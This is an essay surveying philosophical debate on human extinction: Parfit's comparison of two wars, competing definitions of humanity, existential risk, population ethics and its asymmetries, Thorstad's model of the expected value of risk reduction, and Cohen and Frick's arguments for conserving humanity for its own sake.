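# The value of the human species, the value of the long future, and humility about human dominance

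## What it means for humanity to go extinct

Human extinction is the permanent end of humanity, whether everyone dies suddenly or a last generation has no children. Philosophers disagree about how bad it would be, and those who agree it would be terrible often disagree about why. Some point to the people who would die, others to the lives and achievements that would never exist, or to the loss of humanity itself. A minority think the world would be better without us. Much of the present discussion goes back to a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

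Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before it, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes most people would choose the difference between peace and the first war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Counting deaths gives the opposite answer, since in a world of eight billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit bases his claim instead on the long future that only the second war would prevent. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He expects two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret all the happiness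 that never came about. The other group sees little value in the mere sum and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts, progress towards a just world), whose highest achievements would come in later centuries.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the first war recover. If the remaining 1% could never rebuild, much of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

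### Dying out and no longer existing

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. A war that kills everyone involves both, since it kills billions of people and leaves a world with no people in it. The horror of the process makes it hard to tell what we think of the state. Imagining a voluntary end makes this easier. Suppose everyone now alive freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies of old age a little over a century from now. Humanity is gone, but nobody was killed and no life ended early. Anyone who still thinks something terrible has happened must be objecting to the state. Sidgwick thought so, and described a universal refusal to have children as the greatest of conceivable crimes.

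In reality, the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them, and knowing that everything was ending might make much of what they did pointless. These are harms of the process of going extinct, so we have to imagine the case without them if it is to isolate the state of being extinct.

Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the violent case can mislead in another way. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference if humanity goes extinct is that nobody outlives them.

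Mogensen also compares extinction with survival by considering two possible histories that share the actual past. In one, humanity goes extinct at or before some date *t*, and in the other it still exists after *t*. Because humanity could survive long after *t*, even a near date is compatible with a very long future. One reason to choose a near date is that we have more control over humanity's survival in the near term. Another is that the present may be unusually dangerous, since we have the power to destroy ourselves but lack the wisdom and institutions to live safely with it.

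We still have to specify how humanity survives in the world we compare with extinction. Suppose that a plague kills everyone, and that in the closest alternative world it narrowly fails to do so, but its aftermath kills the survivors a few years later. Compared with that alternative, extinction is almost no loss, and the same reasoning would apply to any extinction at any time. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised the parallel problem about individual deaths. A young person steps absent-mindedly off the kerb and a bus kills her. If we compare this with a crash that injures her so badly that she dies a few weeks later, her death on the day hardly looks like a tragedy. McMahan's remedy is to imagine that the crash never happened and keep the rest of her life as similar as possible. Mogensen treats extinction in the same way, so he compares a war that kills everyone with a world without the war,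 rather than one in which a ruined 1% survives.

The remedy works less well for slow causes. Removing climate change from the scenario would mean changing much of the past as well, and Mogensen admits that it is hard to say what a reasonable compromise would be.

### The meanings of "humanity"

On the simplest reading, humanity is the biological species *Homo sapiens*, and it goes extinct when its last member dies. The dictionary similarly defines humanity as all living human beings taken together. But everyone alive today will be dead within about 120 years even if humanity survives, so humanity must be something that outlasts its members.

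In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024) uses examples from philosophers' work to show that they often mean more than either of these. Johann Frick, who has defended the survival of humanity as a goal in its own right, imagines human generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that any earlier one existed. The species survives, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by humanity has gone. Humanity in this third sense is something like a culture, which people inherit and hand on. A fourth meaning depends only on capacities, not on being human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, speaks of humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would extend the word to any new kinds of moral agent we gave rise to.

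Mogensen describes a case in which humanity is extinct on some of these meanings but not on others. In the far future, no human organisms remain, but billions upon billions of emulated minds run on computers. They derive from long-ago scans of members of *Homo sapiens*, and each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Humanity is extinct on the biological reading, and also on the dictionary reading unless an emulation can be a living human being. If humanity is a culture, it has survived, provided that the emulations remember what people began and carry it on. On the capacities reading, it has survived and is more numerous than ever. Mogensen expects that many of us will see this future as very different in value from what we usually picture when we think of human extinction, and he takes that as a sign that the biological species may be the wrong thing to focus on.

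In Salon (2023), Torres makes similar distinctions between kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction also requires that no successors take our place. Normative extinction happens when there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity. The emulated future is a terminal extinction but not a final one. It might also be a normative one, for instance if the emulations had no conscious experience.

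Mogensen does not choose a definition, because he thinks the choice depends on why we care. Someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists will ask how much future beings resemble present people in mind and body, and will not count radically alien descendants as part of humanity. Someone who cares mainly about the values that will govern the future can accept very strange descendants, as long as they became strange for good reasons, through changes we could endorse. The dispute matters little for extinction in the near future, because the sooner it happens, the more likely it is that humanity and *Homo sapiens* would end together under any sensible definition.

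Finneron-Burns begins with three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives. In "Last Man Standing", a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can just about meet their physical needs but cannot rebuild the population. In "The Stupid Virus", an infection removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it complex language, art and science. In "Hell on Earth", every human being lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She doubts that people who work to prevent extinction would take much comfort from any of these outcomes. If she is right, they mean more by the survival of humanity than the existence of human bodies.

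Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. If reason, culture and flourishing were enough, whatever sort of being had them, machines could take our place without any loss. She suspects that many people would balk at this because they want humans to do the thinking and flourishing. She accepts that they owe an explanation of why human bodies should matter, and she finds one in the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. Objectively, it may make no difference which species writes the music, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. By her definition, humanity has ended in all three of her cases, and also in a world of uploaded minds, however well they live. She concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for human extinction to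 occur.

Finneron-Burns ties the meaning of "humanity" to what we value because, when we ask whether to prevent humanity's extinction, we want the answer to depend on something we have reason to protect. But if flourishing is part of the definition, then a people crushed by tyranny are no longer humanity, and if their grandchildren overthrow the tyrant, humanity seems to come back from extinction, which an extinct species such as the dodo cannot do. It seems more natural to describe Hell on Earth as a world in which humanity survives but has lost much of what made its survival worth wanting. Finneron-Burns notices this alternative when she discusses Frick, who holds that we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state. She finds it unclear whether he considers flourishing part of what humanity is or part of what gives it value. If the two are kept separate, people can argue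 about whether humanity's survival is good without the definition settling the question.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" covers more than extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used it for a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will be annihilated or that its potential will be permanently and drastically curtailed. Potential here means the good future that intelligent life could still bring about.

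Either loss can happen without the other. A repressive world government that no one could ever overthrow would destroy the potential while billions of people lived on. *Homo sapiens* might also use technology to change itself until its members could no longer interbreed with people like us, which would make the biological species extinct. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what we became. By his definition humanity would not have died out, so the example shows only that biological extinction need not destroy the potential. Extinction in the wider sense would destroy no potential if it came when the universe could no longer support life. That is presumably why Bostrom specified "premature" extinction in his later wording, from 2013.

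Whether Parfit's first war is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors can do. If they rebuild, it is a horror from which humanity recovers. If they remain a small population living in misery forever, Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity has not gone extinct.

### Welfare, axiology and final value

To say that extinction would be bad, or worse than some alternative, we need a theory that ranks outcomes, which philosophers call an axiology. As Mogensen uses the term, an axiology compares whole possible worlds, each roughly a complete history of everything, from no particular person's point of view. It does not by itself determine what anyone ought to do. For example, a person could believe that a world with more happy people would be better and still deny that anyone has a duty to have children.

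Most theories of value give a large place to welfare, which is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Theories of population usually assume a zero level of welfare, above which lives are worth living and below which they are not. Mogensen asks about human survival, but because welfare is not confined to humans, his answer has to count every being whose interests matter in their own right. At present, the vast majority of those beings are nonhuman animals.

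Nobody knows how the future would go, so survival is a gamble. Let *V* be the value that an axiology gives to a world. One natural way to assess the gamble is to compare the expected value of *V* supposing humanity survives past *t* with its expected value supposing humanity is extinct by then. Mogensen leaves open whether expected value is the right way to assess such gambles, but some method is needed.

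A thing may also be valuable for reasons other than anyone's welfare. Frick says that something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, independently of its instrumental value, which comes from what it brings about. Medicine has instrumental value because it makes people well. If humanity has final value, its disappearance would be a loss even if it lowered nobody's welfare.

Frick adds that we can cherish or protect a thing of final value without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns agrees that we can want the Great Sphinx of Giza to last without wanting a second one, but she points out that humans die. She compares humanity to a forest. We can preserve a forest without planting other forests, but we have to keep planting trees in it. Someone who values humanity for its own sake therefore has a reason to want new people, but only enough for humanity to continue, and she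 thinks it is unclear how many that is.

The good of humanity as a species can also conflict with the good of individual people. If climate change threatens extinction, people alive today might have to give up travel, meat and many conveniences so that humanity could last longer, and in theory the sacrifice could be severe enough to cause real suffering. Finneron-Burns is not sure that any value humanity has would outweigh that suffering.

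### Three families of view

Torres sorts positions on extinction into three families. Almost everyone in all three accepts that a violent end would be terrible for the people who experienced it. They disagree about what, if anything, the absence of humanity afterward adds.

On the first family of views, which Torres broadly favours, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in how it happens. A war gets worse as its death toll rises towards 100%, but the last death has no special significance. Parfit's second war is worse than his first by 80 million deaths, which is an enormous difference but far smaller than he believed. If people freely chose to have no children, and the last of them lived out their lives in reasonable comfort, there would be nothing to regret on these views.

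According to the second family of views, the end of humanity would be a loss beyond any deaths involved. Parfit belongs here, as do both of the groups he expected to agree with him. They disagree about whether the loss is future happiness, future achievement, or humanity itself as something valuable for its own sake, and therefore about how large it is. On all of these views, even a painless and voluntary end can count as a disaster.

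Members of the third family think that being extinct would be better than surviving. The South African philosopher David Benatar, for example, holds that it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people. He and most others who share this conclusion want people to stop having children, but they condemn mass killing as firmly as their opponents do.

Some people have thought that a much more common belief, the procreation asymmetry, leads to the same conclusion. It holds that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. The Danish philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last few inhabitants of the Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions who might descend from them, a few would surely be miserable. That misery would be a reason not to have children, and the happiness of the others would not offset it, so the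 asymmetry seems to favour letting humanity end. Mogensen rejects this inference because it assumes that adding something bad to something neutral always makes the total bad. He argues that people who accept the asymmetry have strong independent reasons to deny that assumption.

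## The argument from humanity's cosmic potential

Parfit thought that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because of the long future it would prevent. Written out in full, the argument from that future has four premises:

1. If humanity survives, vastly many people could live in the future.
2. Their lives would be good on balance.
3. Additional good lives make the world better.
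4. If humanity dies out, none of these people will ever live.

If all four are true, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the loss of the people it killed. Many supporters also conclude that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction does more good than almost anything else we could do. That conclusion also depends on how much risk remains afterward, because we could avoid extinction in this century and still lose the future in the next.

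### The size of the future

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) compares the age of our species, about 200,000 years, with the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will remain habitable. That is enough time for millions of future generations. If people learn to live beyond the Earth, humanity could last for trillions of years and live on billions of worlds.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates how many lives such spans of time could contain. His most cautious estimate leaves out space travel and artificial minds. Like Parfit, he supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and he adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. If people also settled the reachable universe, he estimates at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life.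 His largest estimate, at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, assumes that most future minds will be emulations running on computers.

The largest figure goes back to a 2003 paper by Bostrom about what he called astronomical waste, meaning the worthwhile lives that never come about while the universe's resources go unused. Even with numbers this large, he thinks safety matters much more than haste. A civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could ever obtain, so it would lose little by starting a few million years late compared with never starting at all.

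On these estimates, small reductions in risk look enormously valuable. Using the cautious estimate, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Bostrom also considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, giving the estimate of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being correct. He says this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives, but his assumptions give 10³⁰ (10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰).

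He gets these results by assuming that two similar lives have twice the value of one. He also assumes that a life counts the same no matter when someone lives it or whether that person already exists.

### Humanity as a means

In this argument, the value lies in future lives, and humanity matters only because it can bring them about. Bostrom doesn't mind if our descendants cease to be *Homo sapiens*, as long as they become something desirable. He even thinks permanently losing the chance to transform human nature might be an existential catastrophe. If another species or machines could produce lives just as good, the argument would give us little reason to insist on humans.

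Bostrom takes the same attitude to stagnation. Suppose technology levels off somewhat above its present state, and billions of people lead contented lives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Bostrom classes this future as permanent stagnation and considers it comparable in seriousness to extinction, because almost all of humanity's cosmic potential goes unused. On his figures, the 10¹⁶ lives in such a future are a vanishingly small fraction of the 10⁵² that are possible. Someone who cared about humanity for its own sake would hardly consider the two outcomes comparably bad.

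Ord describes existential risks as threats to "humanity's longterm potential", which for him includes more than the number of future lives. He hopes for an end to disease, poverty and injustice, and for kinds of flourishing that we can't yet imagine. A person could want all this without thinking that a larger population is better, so his wording can appeal to people who would reject Bostrom's calculations. But on this view, humanity still matters mainly for what it might achieve.

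### Whether more good lives are better

If a couple who would have a happy child decide not to have one, few people would say that they have made the world worse. The procreation asymmetry fits this reaction. It holds that adding a happy life is neutral, which implies that the happy lives extinction prevents are no loss.

Holtug thought that the asymmetry even favoured extinction. Mogensen's answer to him depends on what "neutral" means, and uses cases of a kind that the philosopher John Broome devised. The numbers are the lifetime welfare of two people, Afryea and Beom-seok.

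| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Outcomes B and E each add one good life to A. If "neutral" meant "exactly as good", B and E would both be exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But E is better than B for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so B and E can't be equally good. Defenders of the asymmetry have to say instead that B is neither better than A, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

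B and C contain the same people, but C has more total welfare, shared equally, so C is better than B. If C were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, which it isn't. So C is not worse than A, even though Afryea has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, the addition of a new life, is neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because the new life swallows up her loss. In the same way, the happy lives in Holtug's example can swallow up the badness of the miserable ones, so it no longer follows that ending humanity would be better.

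Greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. E is not better than A, because it only adds a life worth living. E is better than D, since it has more welfare in total, shared equally. If D were better than A, E would be better than A too, so D can't be better than A, even though Afryea is better off in D. Suppose that humanity's survival would also bring great art or a more just world. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may have to say that the new lives neutralise these goods as well, and that extinction would be no worse than survival. The asymmetry may therefore weaken the case for survival by more than the value of the happy lives, though it doesn't support extinction.

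Mogensen finds a similar fault in Benatar's argument that it is always worse to come into existence. Benatar holds that the pain in a life counts against starting it, but the pleasure doesn't count in favour, because if the life never starts there is nobody to miss the pleasure. Yet he allows that a life of mild pleasure without any pain would be no worse than never existing. Such a life might have welfare of 1 in each half. A life with 5 in the first half and −1 in the second seems clearly better, even though it contains some pain. If so, it can't be worse than never existing either.

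Other theories do give value to additional lives, though they differ on which ones. Under total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so a life with positive welfare adds just as much value to a population of trillions as to a population of ten. Bostrom's calculation fits most naturally with this view.

Total utilitarianism also seems to lead to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of people with wonderful lives, there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, that would be better. A crowded, dreary cosmos could then be better than a smaller civilisation where everyone flourishes. Some philosophers avoid this by comparing outcomes first by their total of higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, and considering lower pleasures only to break ties. On this view, 10⁵² lives of mild pleasure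 would be worth less than a population of people with rich lives.

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding the results together. If *c* is 4, a life with a welfare of 10 adds 6 to the value of the world, while a life at 3 subtracts 1, even though it is worth living. This is another way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. It also favours one long life with a welfare of 10 over two shorter lives at 5 each.

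The economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy in which emulated minds do most of the work through "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to complete one task. Even a happy spur may live too briefly to reach a positive critical level. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future would be a moral catastrophe on this theory, whereas a total utilitarian might welcome it. Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ years of experience could be wonderful or terrible depending on how they are divided into lives.

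Average utilitarianism evaluates outcomes by the sum of welfare divided by the number of individuals. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have shown that when a very large population is beyond our influence, this works roughly like a critical-level theory, with the critical level *c* equal to that population's average welfare. Past individuals form such a population, and most of them were wild animals. If their lives were bad on average, *c* is negative, and adding future lives that are somewhat worse than nothing could still improve the world by raising the average.

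Most philosophers who work on population find it very hard to accept average utilitarianism's implication that adding miserable people is good if it raises the average. Mogensen and colleagues found that non-philosophers tended to approve of such additions when given concrete examples, but to disapprove when asked about them in the abstract. Average utilitarianism also makes the size of the future less important than Bostrom supposes. Once future people greatly outnumber everyone else, the average is already close to theirs, so multiplying their number again barely changes it.

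A separate difficulty is that if inequality is bad, and more people means more inequality, it would in one respect be best if nobody else were born. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has a way to resist this. A world with one person at welfare level 10 and 999 people at 20 has 999 unequal pairs, while a world with one person at each level has only one. But the larger world also has 498,501 equal pairs, and if equal relations are good in themselves, it may be better even in terms of equality. Mogensen finds it credible that only inequality counts, as the argument against new births requires. Even so, egalitarians can hold that the welfare of future people outweighs the inequalities between them.

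### Whether the future would be good

On the total view, the value of the future is the average value of a life multiplied by the number of lives. If the average future life had even slightly negative value, 10¹⁶ of them would make humanity's survival a disaster. Ord's appeal to humanity's potential doesn't settle whether the future will be good, since it concerns only what humanity could achieve. Mogensen observes that pessimists might agree about our potential and still expect us to waste it. Parfit leaned towards optimism in his last years, but he wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good.

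In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz assume a total view and begin by extrapolating from the present to a future in which humanity as we know it spreads through space and takes animals along. They think the human part of this future would probably be good, since most people report being content with their lives and many measures of human well-being have improved. But the overall value depends on how much animals count. In their model, it is positive when they weight each being by its number of neurons, and negative when they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. They conclude that we can't tell from extrapolation alone whether such a future would be good.

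Their second approach is to ask what future people will want and what they will be able to do. Technology will give them far more power to shape the world to their liking. They will probably care about some things that we would value on reflection, and about others to which we are indifferent. They are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if people mostly use their power to get what they want, more good than bad should result.

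This is persuasive about what powerful people will do on purpose, but much less persuasive about side effects. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves note that farmers developed factory farming to supply meat, not to hurt animals, yet it does enormous harm.

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) makes a pessimistic case centred on beings who can't defend themselves. Jacy Reese Anthis wrote it for the Sentience Institute, an organisation he co-founded that studies the expansion of moral concern. He expects that a large share of future beings may be "small, weird minds that lack political power". Their owners could use them as workers, experimental subjects or entertainment. Someone might also threaten to torture simulated minds to extract resources from a rival who cares about them. Past progress is limited evidence against such outcomes because it has mostly benefited a narrow range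 of beings. Reported happiness in the American General Social Survey has changed little since 1972, so progress may not even have made people much happier.

Anthis scores each of these points and each argument for optimism, including the argument from what future people will want. Depending on how he combines the scores, the total is highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are subjective, and the percentages show how the total varies with the method of combining them, not how likely the future is to be bad. He concludes only that the expected value of humanity's expansion into space is not highly positive, and he would rather work on improving the quality of the future than on making sure it happens.

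One reply is to leave the decision to people who will know more than we do. Bostrom thinks our present ideas about value may be badly confused, which is a reason to preserve humanity and improve its judgement. If wiser descendants found that expanding into space would do more harm than good, they could decide against it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that this option is worth much, even though they favour reducing the risk of extinction. Indifferent or malicious agents would probably control the worst futures, and they would make worse choices than we would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz support work to reduce extinction risk partly because it often promotes peace and international cooperation, which would improve the future if humanity survives. This is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't show that survival itself is good.

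### How much of the future to expect

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that the future would be good and that new lives add value. In *High risk, low reward*, he asks what follows if the risk of extinction is as high as many supporters of the argument believe. Ord, for example, puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*. In every century, including this one, there is the same probability *r* that humanity goes extinct, in which case neither that century nor any later one has value. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

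V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *r* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves rV = v(1 − r), so

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth 4*v*, the value of just four centuries, if the risk is 20% per century, and 999*v* if the risk is 0.1%. Bostrom's cautious estimate is 10¹⁶ future lives, or a billion in each of ten million centuries. If the risk stayed at 20%, we could expect only about four billion of them.

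Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, we get this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Surviving the century is worth 5*v*, so the expected value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of a century's value. With a starting risk of 2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but surviving is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only *v*.

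The result is so much smaller than Bostrom's because he multiplied the entire potential of the future by a reduction in the overall risk of losing it. In the simple model, an action makes only one century safer and leaves every later century as dangerous as before.

Thorstad considers several assumptions that would make reducing extinction risk more valuable. We might be able to cut the risk in every future century at once, but at *r* = 20%, a 10% cut of that kind is worth only five-ninths of a century. Later centuries might also be better than this one. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5*v*, and it rises to 49,950*v* if the risk is only 0.2% per century. So the higher people think the risk of extinction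 is, the harder it is for them to show that reducing it has astronomical value.

Large stakes return if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in every century after that. The safe period would then be worth 999*v*. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds 2 percentage points to our chance of getting through the century, and we then have an 80% chance of getting through the next one. The expected gain from reaching safety is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or about 16*v*. Thorstad works out the gain for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of later risk:

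| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the later risk were one in ten million, humanity could expect to last about another billion years. If the danger lasted two centuries, the gain would be about 160,000*v*. If it lasted fifty centuries, humanity would almost certainly not reach safety whatever we did now. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, it makes sense to go to great lengths to survive until Monday. If it will last all year, the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

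Defenders of the argument have to explain why the risk would fall so soon and so far. Ord thinks the present situation can't last, because our power has outgrown our wisdom. Within a few centuries, humanity will either learn to protect itself or very probably lose its future. This is a reason to think the danger will be brief, but not by itself a reason to think we will survive it. Ord also hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that Ord gives few details of how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Unity, for instance, would lead each country to act for everyone instead of only for its own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then be protecting only twenty times as many people as before, and India or China fewer than seven times as many.

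The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more. In his model, they may end up spending enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of the danger. People who expect high risks mostly worry about new technology, and research into safety can itself create dangerous technology. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, for instance, could also direct one towards it.

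Bostrom gives further reasons to expect a civilisation to be safe once it has developed most of the technology it ever could. With many self-sustaining settlements in space, a disaster on one planet would not kill everyone. There would be few dangerous inventions left to make, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats. Thorstad agrees that settlements would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. An engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence could travel between nearby planets, and settlements far enough apart to offer protection will not exist for many millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence ends the dangerous period, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority able to control the risks.

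A defender doesn't have to be confident in any of these accounts. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it drops to one in ten million after two centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1,600*v* in expectation, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To bring that back down to the value of a few centuries, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is far less likely than 1%, or that we shouldn't let a small chance of an enormous future dominate our decisions.

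## The argument that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake

In the argument from cosmic potential, humanity matters because it can bring about good lives, so anything else that did this equally well could take its place. Some philosophers think that humanity is also worth keeping for its own sake. Their case starts from a general view that the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. This view is distinct from political conservatism, and a socialist could hold it about an old library.

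One of Cohen's examples, which the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2021) quotes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, is a fine statue. Someone could make a somewhat better one, but only by destroying the original. Cohen thinks a person who happily made the exchange would be treating the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". If only the amount of beauty in the world mattered, we should be as willing to swap the statue for a better one as to swap a ten-dollar bill for a twenty. Cohen thinks we should care about the statue itself, and regret its destruction even if the world ends up with more beauty.

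Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. In "particular valuing", a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is. A museum visitor can value a painting this way without any connection to it. "Personal valuing" depends on a special relation between the thing and the person. A man might treasure a watch because his father wore it, and he wouldn't expect a stranger to feel the same. Cohen also considers, more briefly, the idea that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

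Both kinds of valuing could apply to humanity. With personal valuing, only those with the right relation to humanity, such as its own members, would have a reason to keep it. Particular valuing could give a reason to anyone who saw what was valuable about humanity, including a visitor from another planet.

The bias toward keeping existing valuable things is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could justify replacing one, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes in its review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's paper. The bias also covers only things that are valuable on the whole. Mogensen points out that Cohen would not have us conserve an unjust social arrangement just because it is valuable in some respect.

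Some people reject the bias even within these limits, because they prize novelty or think that preferring what already exists is a mistake in reasoning. Many economists and philosophers assume that status quo bias, the tendency to favour things as they are, is always irrational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel argues that this bias is sometimes fully rational, and that a bias towards existing things of value would explain some compelling parts of ordinary morality.

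### Conservatism and the greater value

Suppose an old statue is worth 10 and a new one would be worth 11. Maximising consequentialism, the view that we should always bring about the best outcome, seems to require us to destroy the old statue to make the new one. A conservative would keep the old statue and accept the lower total. Cohen concluded that conservatism and maximising consequentialism are incompatible.

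Mogensen replies that this doesn't follow. Conservatism is a claim about how to respond to individual things, whereas an axiology ranks whole outcomes. That ranking can depend partly on how long valuable things last. A crude ranking could deduct 5 whenever someone destroys a valuable thing. Replacing the statue would then score 6 (11 − 5), and keeping it would score 10. A conservative could therefore keep the statue and still always choose the best outcome.

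This answer works better for particular valuing than for personal valuing. An axiology isn't tied to any particular person's point of view, so it can't include the extra weight that a man gives to his own father's watch. It also couldn't include a bias towards whatever exists during the chooser's lifetime, because people in different centuries would then need different rankings. But Mogensen notes that Cohen rejects such a bias and thinks we should treat conserving future things the same way as conserving present ones.

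This kind of ranking may still miss part of what conservatives care about. If destruction is simply a bad thing to minimise, we should smash one statue whenever that would stop someone else from smashing two equally good ones. A conservative might refuse out of respect for the statue in front of her. This objection matters less for extinction, because there is only one humanity.

### Frick's argument

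Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that our reason to prevent extinction comes from the value of humanity itself. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanity has final value because of its capacities.
2. If a thing has final value and is able to last, the appropriate response to its value includes caring that it continues.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

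In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick lists human capacities including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge, and a sense of history. Few people would deny that these are valuable. But as Mogensen says, we are also capable of profound evil, and of callous indifference to it. Since Cohen's conservatism applies only to what is valuable on the whole, listing our good qualities isn't enough to show that we should conserve humanity. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that humanity lost its worthy status with the Holocaust.

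Frick supports the second premise with a distinction the philosopher T. M. Scanlon drew between values we respond to by promoting them and values we respond to by respecting and protecting the things that embody them. The relief of pain seems to be a value of the first sort, since it is better to relieve more pain. The value of a language seems different. If a scholar admired everything about an ancient language but didn't care whether anyone went on speaking it, we would suspect that she hadn't grasped its value. But we wouldn't fault her for not wanting there to be twice as many languages.

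Frick thinks we first have to establish that we have any reason at all to preserve humanity. He takes no stand on how weighty that reason is, or on what exactly it gives us reason to do.

### Lasting longer without growing larger

Frick's argument explains why many people want humanity to last but don't want the largest possible population. Imagine two histories. In the first, ten trillion people live good lives in a single century, after which humanity dies out. In the second, ten billion people live in each of a thousand centuries. Both histories contain ten trillion lives, so if the lives are equally good, total utilitarians must rank the histories equally. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick uses a comparison of this kind to argue against the view that we should prevent extinction in order to add happy lives. If we value humanity itself, we have a reason to prefer the second history, because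 humanity lasts a thousand times longer in it. We don't have the same kind of reason to want eleven billion people in each century instead of ten billion.

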